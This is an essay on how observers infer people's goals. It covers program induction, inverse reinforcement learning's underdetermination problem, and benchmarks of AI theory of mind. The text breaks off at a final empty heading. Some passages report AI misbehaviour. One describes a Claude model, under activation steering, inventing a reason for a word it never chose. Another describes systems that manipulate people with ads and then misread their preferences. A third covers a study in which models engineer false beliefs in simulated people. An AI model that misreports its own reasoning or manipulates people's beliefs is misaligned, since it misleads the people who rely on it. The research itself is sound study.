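An observer can often predict what someone will do without attributing a goal or an intention. People waiting at a crossing will usually walk when the light turns green, wherever they are going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, treat such routines as short computer programs. Their system, ROTE, works as follows:

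1. A language model sees a record of what someone did in each situation, and writes many short Python programs that could have produced it.
2. ROTE uses Bayes' rule to weigh the programs by how well they fit the record. To allow for mistakes, it gives the action that a program predicts a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions.
3. It runs the most probable programs in the current situation and combines their predictions.

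The calculation resembles inverse planning, but it infers programs instead of goals. Running a finished program is much faster than querying a language model about every new step.

To test ROTE on human behavior, Jha and colleagues had 10 participants act out 10 routines in a simple grid world. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a routine and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as these observers at predicting the next step, and more accurate than three other methods, including one that infers beliefs and goals. It beat the observers on repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. The observers were much better than ROTE at predicting a person who was carrying all the pink blocks to a corner, because it helps there to see what the person is trying to do.

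The test favoured scripts, because participants were acting out routines that the researchers had originally written as programs. ROTE also did better than the other methods in a household simulator, but there it was predicting AI agents that chose from a list of 19 tools. The results are promising for routine behaviour, but there is little evidence yet about people pursuing their own aims at home. Scripts and goals also aren't sharply distinct, since a program that finds pink blocks and takes them to a corner effectively has a goal.

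The script "if there is smoke, open the window" predicts correctly in the dead-battery case, but only because it ignores the battery. It will still predict an open window after someone tells Mara that the alarm can't sound. The robot also can't use it to judge whether she would mind the fan. Jha and colleagues say that their method predicts only actions, although they suggest that a program's internal states might amount to beliefs if a belief is just a tendency to act in certain ways.

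### When researchers can change the earlier state

The robot cannot directly check what Mara had in mind before the window opened. Researchers can do something similar with language models, because they can record and alter a model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used these methods to study how Anthropic's Claude models judge whether they meant to say something.

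In each trial, Lindsey gave a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

In other trials, he also added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activity at the point where it read the sentence, before the planted answer. He made the pattern by recording the model's activity in response to a question about bread and subtracting the average for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread.

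Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. A pattern for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did the right pattern when he added it after the planted answer. This suggests that the model was using some trace of its earlier activity, not just checking whether "bread" was a likely answer given the conversation. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in other models.

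Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that the setting is artificial. In another of his experiments, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept only about 20% of the time. The intention here is also very slight. The model may have represented a word in advance, but it had no plan to carry out and nothing to commit to in Bratman's sense.

The model's mistake resembles the case of the nephew who wants his uncle dead and then runs him over by accident. In both, an earlier state of mind matches the outcome, but the person or model didn't bring the outcome about intentionally. The injected pattern had no part in producing "bread", because Lindsey would have planted the word without it. The model seems to have taken the match as a sign that it had meant to say the word.

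Lindsey could identify the mistake because he controlled both the earlier state and the answer. The robot controls neither, so it can't add the thought of an open window to Mara's mind and check whether she then claims to have opened it on purpose. It can observe only her actions, the state of the kitchen and what she says. Asking her is still worthwhile, but her answer could be wrong for the same reason. If she was thinking of opening the window when her elbow caught the latch, she might sincerely say that she meant to open it.

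## Why behaviour alone does not settle the goal

Even if the robot had watched Mara's kitchen for years and could predict everything she would do there, it might not know what she wants, because several incompatible accounts of her goals could lead to the same predictions. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning both face the problem that behaviour alone does not settle the goal. Inverse planning usually compares a short list of goals, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour by searching among all possible reward functions. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in inverse reinforcement learning.

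### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) works out every reward function that would make a given behaviour optimal. There are always many, including one that gives zero reward to everything. If nothing matters to Mara, opening the window is optimal because it is no worse than anything else she could do, but every other action is optimal for the same reason.

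An early way to exclude the zero reward is to prefer rewards that make the best action much better than the second best, as Martin describes in a university lecture on the method. This gives the observer an answer, but nothing in Mara's behaviour supports it. She may have found the window and the back door almost equally good.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes none of Mara's choices, and neither does adding rewards and penalties that cancel out. For example, a reward function could give her 990 points for opening the window and take away 1,000 when she shuts it one step later. If a point one step away is worth 0.99 of a point now, the penalty is worth exactly 990 points when she opens the window, so the two together can't affect what she does. If she leaves the window open longer, a penalty of 10 points for each extra step makes the total cancel too.

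Mistakes can help the observer. Someone who chooses noisily takes good options more often than bad ones, which gives the observer evidence about how they rank options that a person who always took the best one would never choose. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if people follow the softmax rule, and the observer knows this and their complete behaviour, the remaining ambiguity is harmless because all the rewards that still fit rank the possible ways of behaving in the same order. The zero reward no longer fits, because under it Mara would choose at random.

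So the observer could get a long way if it knew the planner.

### Behaviour reflects a planner and a reward together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer knows neither the planner nor the reward. They treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward R and produces a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward fit the person if:

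p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, in which the observer already knows the person's whole policy. Watching for longer can't help, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do. But every reward is still compatible with that policy. Whatever reward the observer attributes to Mara, one possible planner produces her behaviour regardless of that reward.

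At least four explanations fit her behaviour with the window:

| Her planner | Her reward | What a robot would do to help |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly rational | She wants the smoke out | Clear the smoke |
| Perfectly irrational, so she always does what serves her worst | She wants the smoke in | Keep the smoke in |
| Perfectly rational, but looks only one step ahead | She values each thing she does for its own sake | Leave her to it |
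| Ignores rewards and simply opens windows | She wants nothing | Nothing |

The perfectly irrational Mara wants the opposite of what the sensible explanation implies, but she also does the opposite of what would get it, so the two reversals cancel out and she behaves normally. If p is a planner that turns a reward R into behaviour, and −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R).

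No action the robot could take would be acceptable under every explanation of the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward that fits the behaviour and under which the robot's actions fall short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible outcome does.

Bayes' rule doesn't help either. In the earlier softmax example, a Mara who wanted the smoke out had a 0.91 probability of opening the window. A perfectly irrational Mara who wanted the smoke in, with the same values reversed and β = −1, has the same probability of opening it. Watching her open a hundred windows therefore wouldn't change the relative probability the robot gives the two explanations, whether it started out thinking the sensible one was 1,000 times as probable or that the two were equally probable. The earlier calculations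 avoided this problem only because they assumed the planner from the start.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

The obvious response is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. The perfectly irrational Mara certainly seems more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue as follows:

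1. Any planner and reward that fit Mara can produce her policy with one short extra instruction, which is to run the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few short instructions are enough to build an odd pair. For example, "do this whatever the reward is" gives the planner of a Mara who wants nothing.
3. The odd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
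4. The sensible pair has to specify more. It must separate what Mara wants from her mistakes, and that takes information which isn't in the policy.

The paper illustrates the fourth step with an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible description of these people has to include how strong this bias is in each case and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, not just that it exists.

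The first three steps amount to a proof, provided the programming language is reasonable. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair was the shortest program, but only by building the answer into it. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth step as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Even if they were wrong about that step, simplicity would still fail to separate the sensible pair from its perfectly irrational counterpart, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

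They also show that the problem remains when the measure of simplicity counts running time. An editor's note on Armstrong's shorter version of the argument says that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the ways machine learning systems favour simple models, though the argument gives some reason to think those would fail too.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Nobody seriously thinks Mara wants the smoke in. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which observation can't supply. The question is how many of these assumptions an AI needs.

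Readers of Armstrong's shorter version thought a few assumptions might be enough. One argued that he could reject the idea that he was perfectly irrational or wanted nothing, because he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Another suggested requiring the planner to be much better than random at getting the reward, but noticed that this might favour simple instrumental subgoals, which could lead a robot to treat means as ends.

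Armstrong replied that the listed absurdities are easy to rule out, but many less obvious wrong answers remain. He seems right. Suppose Mara often leaves the window open for an hour and complains when the heating bill arrives. She may care about fresh air more than money and enjoy complaining, or she may care about money and forget about the window. Both explanations make her roughly rational, but the robot should shut the window only if the second is correct.

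A plausible assumption may also be false. In the same discussion, another reader imagined that people's actions were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understood. An AI that assumed people were better than random at getting what they want might then infer that they wanted that future.

A robot can learn about Mara's mistakes from tasks where it already knows her goal. If she says she is looking for the window key and searches the same drawer three times, the robot learns that she searches badly, not that she likes the drawer. But it still has to assume that she meant what she said and that she makes similar mistakes in other tasks.

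### What unlimited data would leave unsolved

Christiano makes a similar point with the "easy" goal inference problem, in which an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The AI has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks that even this problem remains wide open.

Christiano argues that a model can predict someone perfectly without separating their aims from their errors. An AI that only needs to match a human expert can copy the expert, errors included. To do better, it has to identify which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard. He therefore considers the model of human error the most important part of the method.

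Many ways of dividing a person's behaviour into aims and errors predict it equally well, so researchers can't identify the aims by making a model's predictions more accurate, which is how they normally improve a model. Asking what the human brain is really optimising doesn't help either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, and few people would want an AI to pursue that on their behalf.

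He accepts that the problem is manageable in narrow domains such as driving, where people are nearly rational and a simple account of their mistakes is nearly right. He does not count designing a city among them. Mara's window is much closer to the driving case. If the robot assumes that she knows what smoke alarms do and would avoid waking her baby, it will rarely be badly wrong. The problem matters more for an AI that makes large decisions for people when nobody can easily tell what a mistake would look like.

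### How much a slightly wrong planner matters

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Researchers have reached different conclusions about this.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) includes a result about tasks with a continuous range of actions. It proves that, for any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. This person is very contrived, though, because their unusual behaviour occurs at precisely the actions the observer happened to see.

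They then proved that this can't happen if behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this condition:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the planner

The number c is larger when behaviour reveals more about the reward. The planner's error measures how far the predicted probabilities of each action are from the true ones. Halving this error halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where the condition fails, so an observer can't assume it holds.

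Their experiments were more encouraging. They simulated people in small grid worlds who underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, or who cared too much about the near future. Small errors in the planner led to small errors in the reward.

They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land on a pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its planner.

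Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measured error by the numerical distance between rewards, which can mislead. A tiny reward and its negative are numerically close, yet the behaviour that maximises one minimises the other. Skalse and Abate instead compared how rewards rank ways of behaving, using a scale from 0 to 1.

They proved that if the observer is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. At that distance, the two rewards are almost unrelated. For example, the payments for opening and shutting the window cancelled because a point one step away was worth 0.99 of a point now. If it is really worth 0.98, the charge for shutting the window is worth only 980 when Mara opens it. Opening and shutting the window then seems to earn her 10 points, as much as the silent alarm was worth in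 an earlier example. However close the two discount rates are, large enough payments will produce an error of this size. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to get the rate exactly right.

The same applies to what people believe their actions will do, as in the case of the dead smoke alarm.

A wrong β does not cause this problem if the observer knows someone's complete behaviour. It only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking unchanged, as Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the earlier example, changing β from 0.5 to 2 raised the probability of smoke from 0.39 to 0.65 because the robot had seen only one action, and β determined how much that action counted as evidence.

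The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow any reward, including ones with enormous amounts that cancel out. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was a position, so a numerically close estimate was nearly right. An observer can protect itself by considering only a few sensible goals, which is why Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards. But they point out that the true reward has to be among those that remain, so a robot that hadn't listed the wasp would still miss it.

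The Lunar Lander result also depended on knowing where the pad was, which let the researchers model the players' mistakes. A household robot usually lacks this kind of information. If the researchers had known only that players kept crashing in the same place, they might have concluded that the players wanted to crash there.

### Relying on a shared human psychology

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about them, even though the same argument applies to their inferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

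Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, suggests that these assumptions arise because people understand others partly by using their own minds as a model, which he calls an empathy machine. If Mara's neighbour sees smoke and an open window, he imagines being in her kitchen, and it never occurs to him that she wants smoke. This works because he and Mara have similar minds. Because it feels effortless, people easily mistake it for a simple inference from the facts.

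An AI doesn't automatically share people's understanding of one another. Armstrong compares the sentence "Thor is angry" with the theory of electromagnetism. The sentence seems simpler to people because they already understand anger, but a program that had to explain anger from scratch would be far longer than one for electromagnetism. He argues that an AI could watch every video feed in the world, predict people perfectly, and still conclude that they are fully rational and want whatever they get.

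He goes further and says that this AI wouldn't be wrong, because preferences are an interpretation of a person and not a fact about them. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it shows only that behaviour doesn't determine preferences. Something else might determine them, such as what happens in the person's brain.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he has a pair of tens, which is unlikely. She calls his bet rather than folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. We could tell which if we could see the calculation she used and knew what each part of it stood for, but that is hard enough to work out in a computer program and much harder in a brain.

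A language model has probably learned many of people's shared assumptions from human writing, which would explain why it suggests "to let the smoke out" and not "because she loves draughts". But it would also learn their disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Shared assumptions rule out the absurd explanations, but the robot's judgement of whether Mara was being careful or fussy may still reflect one culture's view.

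### Varying the situation and its consequences

Watching Alice in other games would be easier than looking inside her head. If she could see that Bob's hand was weak and still called, she would probably be playing for money. An observer who already knows how someone plans can settle most questions about what they want by watching them in enough different situations.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives another example, in which two programs play noughts and crosses identically. One searches for winning moves, and the other looks up each move in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program adapts and the second starts losing badly. Smoke outside the house would similarly show whether the person was acting out of habit or because they wanted clean air.

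The robot can learn even more by changing the consequences, for example by silencing the alarm, as in the earlier tests for agency and intended effects. This evidence is very good at distinguishing between ordinary explanations, such as a wish for quiet, a wish for clean air, or habit.

Seeing Mara stay in her chair when the alarm is off does not rule out that she is perfectly irrational. If she wants the alarm to sound but always does what serves that goal worst, she will also stay seated, because her reversed goal and reversed planning cancel out in every situation. It is also possible that she wants nothing and her planner includes the rule "stay seated if the alarm is off". Experiments can therefore rule out many explanations, but only when combined with assumptions about rationality.

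Changing the situation may also change the person. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and from then on presses a different button. The switch may have forced the agent to act against its wishes, freed it to do what it already wanted, or changed what it wants. Even someone who knew the agent's entire program couldn't choose between these descriptions. One reader objected that the example is too simple, since with a living creature we could check whether the switch had harmed it. That check would help in extreme cases, but it would help less if Mara stopped opening the window after a neighbour complained about the smell of burning, because she might have given in or started to care about the neighbour.

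An AI that influences people can also draw false conclusions from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the products.

### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (August 2025) that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is goal-directed. They mainly criticise a 2024 measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a system as more goal-directed the better we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for something.

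Their central objection is that behaviour does not settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, a particular ingredient of the cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. The observer could add another condition to any goal it proposes and get a slightly different goal that explains the same behaviour. Mara may want the smoke out, the smoke out before her programme starts, or the smoke out without the neighbours noticing.

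Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero here, which seems right, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score possible in that maze. They also consider a maze with two mice. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do, so the observer needs further assumptions about how the mice reason, and the computation quickly becomes unmanageable.

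Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights, the internal numbers set by training. The program did no better than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal arrangements. The experiment is weak evidence about large models or brains, since the networks were very simple and the program saw only their weights, not their activity while they worked.

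Rajcic and Søgaard say that such a measurement describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. This fits Dennett's view that several interpretations can be equally good if they predict equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measurement can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they suggest watching how behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations.

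Their argument about the observer's choice of goals and planner is convincing, but it doesn't follow that the results are arbitrary. Two robots with the same list of goals and the same planner would give "smoke" the same probability, and some lists would predict Mara's behaviour much worse than others. We could also answer many of the questions about the mouse. For example, we could replace the cheese with a different cheese and see whether the mouse still runs to it. There are too many such questions to settle them all, but the robot only needs to settle the ones that affect what it should do about the window.

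### Goals that people adopt afterwards

All of this assumes that Mara had a goal for the robot to find. Benson-Tilsen's essay *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* suggests that sometimes a person may have had no goal when they acted. He hypothesizes that people in effect use inverse reinforcement learning on themselves, by looking back at their own behaviour, asking what someone who behaved like that would have been trying to do, and then adopting the answer as a goal.

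In one study, people were much more likely to put up a large, ugly sign in front of their house if they had earlier agreed to display a small one with a similar message. They may have concluded from agreeing to the small sign that they cared about the cause. Fear of snakes may develop in a similar way. Infants pay special attention to snakes without clearly being afraid of them, and people may later explain that attention to themselves by deciding that snakes are dangerous.

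Benson-Tilsen says that even calling the idea a hypothesis may be presumptuous. He asks why children don't conclude from the same attention that snakes are good to eat. He also notes that a good deed sometimes has the opposite effect and makes people feel free to behave worse. Most of his examples have other explanations. For instance, someone might keep supporting a cause to look consistent to the neighbours, though their support should then weaken when nobody is watching.

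The idea is plausible for some long-term values but much less so for Mara's window, because she already wanted the alarm to stay silent before she stood up. It could apply if she had opened the window for no particular reason and later noticed that she slept better. She might then decide that she had opened it for the fresh air, and from then on open it every night for that reason. A robot that inferred this purpose would be right about the later nights but wrong about the first, when she didn't have it yet.

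### Asking the person

The robot could ask Mara why she opened the window. A few words from her can separate goals that would take months of observation to tell apart, such as protecting the baby's sleep and sparing the neighbours. She can also describe plans she hasn't started.

In principle, Mara's answer is just more behaviour. Christiano's table of everything a person would do includes what they would say in reply to any question, and he still considers the problem unsolved. A perfectly irrational Mara would give the same answers as the ordinary one. The robot can learn from what she says only if it assumes that she usually knows what she wants and tells the truth.

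Mara may be mistaken about why she opened the window. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In another study, researchers argued with participants about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some participants changed their minds. If Benson-Tilsen is right, asking someone about a goal might even create it. Mara might say "for the smoke" because it sounds reasonable, and then start to open windows for that reason.

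She may also be dishonest. Suppose the burnt pan has convinced the robot that there is an 82% chance she was clearing smoke and an 18% chance that she wanted fresh air. She says, "I just wanted some fresh air." If that were true, she would say so 95% of the time. If she were embarrassed about the pan, she might say it anyway. With invented numbers for how often she would do that, the robot gets the following:

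| How often she would hide the smoke | Probability that she wanted fresh air |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 10% of the time | 68% |
| 30% of the time | 41% |

The robot can't tell from this answer alone how often she hides the truth. It could compare her answers with what she does on other evenings, and learn that she is reliable about the baby but not about her cooking. That comparison again relies on assumptions about what her behaviour means, but her words and actions often contain different mistakes, so each can help correct the other.

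The robot would also do better to ask Mara what it should do than why she acted. She can answer "Shall I leave the window open?" without reconstructing her reasons or admitting that she burned something. She might later regret her answer, but she would be there to change it if the kitchen got too cold.

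## How well AI systems infer intentions in tests

Language models may have learned some of the assumptions about people that behaviour alone can't supply. Researchers have tested this with games, stories, videos and records of people's actions, and scores vary greatly by type of task.

In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had language models play a six-player word game. Five players receive the same secret word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each round, every player gives a truthful one-sentence clue about their own word, and then everyone votes to remove a player. The spy wins if they survive until only two players are left, or if the vote ties three rounds in a row.

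A good player has to infer everyone's role from the clues, including its own. The researchers compared three kinds of player:

- The first went straight from the clues to its own clue or vote.
- The second proposed a role for each player, then reasoned from those proposals.
- The third also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether each clue fitted its own word. It guessed the other side's word and revised the guess after each vote.

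Four older models, including GPT-4o, took turns as each kind of player. When different kinds played each other, the spies won 9.6%, 13.8% and 17.1% of their games respectively, or 23, 33 and 41 wins out of 240 (30 games for each model and pairing). The difference between 23 and 41 is probably real, but the difference between 23 and 33 could easily be luck. The spy would have won a third of the games if the players had removed someone at random each round, so even the best spies usually gave themselves away.

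These results compare versions of the same models with each other, not with people. Quan and colleagues also acknowledge that the game reduces intention to one of two roles. Having the spy's word is very different from wanting an outcome, such as for a baby to stay asleep.

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, looked at what users want from a model. If someone rewords a request, the answers should stay the same, and if they want something different, the answers should change. Kunievsky and Evans divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares:

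intent sensitivity + articulation sensitivity + model uncertainty = 1

Intent sensitivity is the share of variation in a model's answers that comes from changes in what the user wants, and articulation sensitivity is the share that comes from changes in wording. Model uncertainty is the variation that remains when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

Researchers wrote 24 estimation questions about subjects such as travel, money and health. Each had 12 versions that differed in a relevant detail, such as the income in a question about tax. They reworded the questions by translating them through several languages and back into English, then asked five Llama and Gemma models each wording 25 times. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers from the two smallest models and about 50% for the three larger ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

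This measures consistency, so a model that misunderstood a request in the same way however the user phrased it would still score well. Also, changing the income in a tax question changes the facts more than the user's purpose. Mara's robot has the opposite problem, because the same request, "shut the window", can serve different purposes on different evenings.

### Choosing a goal from a list

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could identify what someone was trying to achieve from some of their actions. The tasks included stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model received the rules of the task, the starting situation and a list of possible goals (about 14 on average), and had to give each goal a probability.

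The researchers compared the models with an older method based on landmarks, which are actions that nobody pursuing a certain goal can avoid. The method scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that have already happened. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal came first or tied for first:

| Share of the actions visible | Landmark method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-4o |
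|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 47 | 67 | 44 |
| 50% | 69 | 45 | 77 | 36 |
| 100% | 99 | 79 | 97 | 45 |

The top row overstates the language models' accuracy, because they often ranked several goals equal first. With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-5.4 put an average of 4.6 goals in first place, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. With 30% visible, it narrowed this to 2.0 goals, but its accuracy fell to 37% because it was ruling out the right goal too soon.

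GPT-4o hardly benefited from seeing more of a plan. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models rely on what people usually do in such situations and fail to combine observations as they accumulate. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, had particular trouble with the longest plans, which averaged 52 actions. Even when it saw every step, it identified the goal in only 54% of these plans, compared with 93% for the landmark method.

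Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, did better than GPT-5.4. It took about seven times as long per problem, so it may have reasoned more before answering, though the two ran on different hardware. The newest model in a robot will therefore not necessarily be the best at inferring intentions.

Videos are closer to what a household robot would see. *IntentVLM* (2026) uses a test called IntentQA, in which a system watches a clip and chooses from several explanations of what someone in it was doing and why. People score about 78%, so they disagree with the official answer on more than one question in five. A system that scored much higher might have learned the habits of the people who wrote the answers.

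*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) examines where models go wrong with videos. It pairs 200 questions with simpler ones about something a viewer would need to see to answer them. Six of the seven models answered 70.5% to 86% of the simpler questions correctly, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points more than on the main questions. They had usually seen what they needed but failed to draw the conclusion. Intent doesn't seem to be a special weakness, though. In a smaller set of matched questions, which included physics against intent, three models' scores differed by only 4 to 8 points between the two sides, which could have been chance.

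### Infants and neural networks

In 2021, researchers were still asking whether neural networks could infer intentions as well as babies do. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, published that year, turned experiments on infants, like Woodward's with the two toys, into short animations for testing machines. A system is shown a simple shape behaving consistently, then has to rate how surprising a later action is.

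In 2023, the psychologist Gala Stojnić and colleagues gave the same tasks to 11-month-old infants and to neural networks. The infants expected the shapes in the tasks to pursue particular objects rather than places, and to take efficient routes. The networks didn't capture these expectations.

The networks had learned from examples, without any built-in idea of a goal. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) had already shown that a system with one built in could do much better, using a form of inverse planning. Since then, most attention has moved to language models, which can answer questions that no baby could. We can't tell from their success at those questions whether they would pass the babies' test, because they get their evidence in words, often including a description of who did what to which object.

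### Changing what someone believes

In most tests, a model answers questions about a person's mind. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to make a person believe something. The models could move people and objects but couldn't tell anyone anything. To make someone wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, a model could let them see it there, send them out of the room and then move it.

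Six models attempted 600 tasks set in places such as a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. Some goals were nested, such as making one person believe that a second person believes something. For comparison, 40 people each did 15 tasks using a click-and-drag display.

GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, who ranked between it and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People's results depended less on the setting than any model's. False beliefs were harder to create than true ones for both people and models, as expected, because creating a false belief requires hiding something.

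This is the best evidence here that a model can use people's beliefs to plan. A system that only recognised familiar stories would struggle to arrange several people's beliefs at once. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better on these questions than on the original tasks, while GPT-5 did about equally well on both.

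The comparison with people isn't exact, because the human participants used a different interface and had to pass two easy tasks before taking part. The tasks are also simplified. Nobody moves unless the model tells them to, and everybody notices everything that happens in their room, whereas Mara might look straight at the smoke alarm and not notice that its light is out.

### Naming a belief without using it

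Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, found a striking weakness with very short stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Gu and colleagues had language models write 3,600 short stories and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all considered valid. Three questions about each story ask whether a character knows something, what the character will do, and whether that action is reasonable. In one story, Mary can't see into the can she is buying, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question. Gu and colleagues report that people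 answer the three questions more consistently than language models do.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is much worse than guessing, so its errors weren't random. It was judging Mary by what was really in the can. A robot that did the same in the kitchen would know that Mara hadn't noticed the dead battery, but still expect her to leave the window shut.

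Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably fix this. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger of the snake without considering that the neighbour didn't know it was there. It predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score for judging behaviour from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o also predicted much better with the reminder, but still judged only 42.2% of the actions correctly.

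Results on the third question may make the problem look worse than it is, because "Was that reasonable?" is ambiguous. It could mean "was it sensible given what she knew?" or "was it a good idea?", and a model answering the second question would be right to say no about buying mouldy crisps. Stories also rarely mention a snake that nobody is going to discover, so a model may predict that the hidden fact will come out. Neither explanation makes the errors much less of a problem for a robot, which needs to predict what people do when the facts stay hidden.

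Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three small open models to find out whether models lack the ability to use beliefs or have it but fail to apply it. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what the character knew in 99.4% of the SimpleToM stories but correctly predicted the character's behaviour in only 28.9%. A reminder raised accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, and combining the reminder with brief extra training on a related question and its answer raised it to 69.7%.

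Much of the failure can be fixed, but the remedies work unevenly. Showing the model a solved example raised its score for predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. On two other tests that Saxena and colleagues used, the gap between naming a mental state and using it was small or reversed. Gu and colleagues had also tested Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 88.1% for knowledge and 38.5% for behaviour, so the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers run the test.

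### What a pass shows

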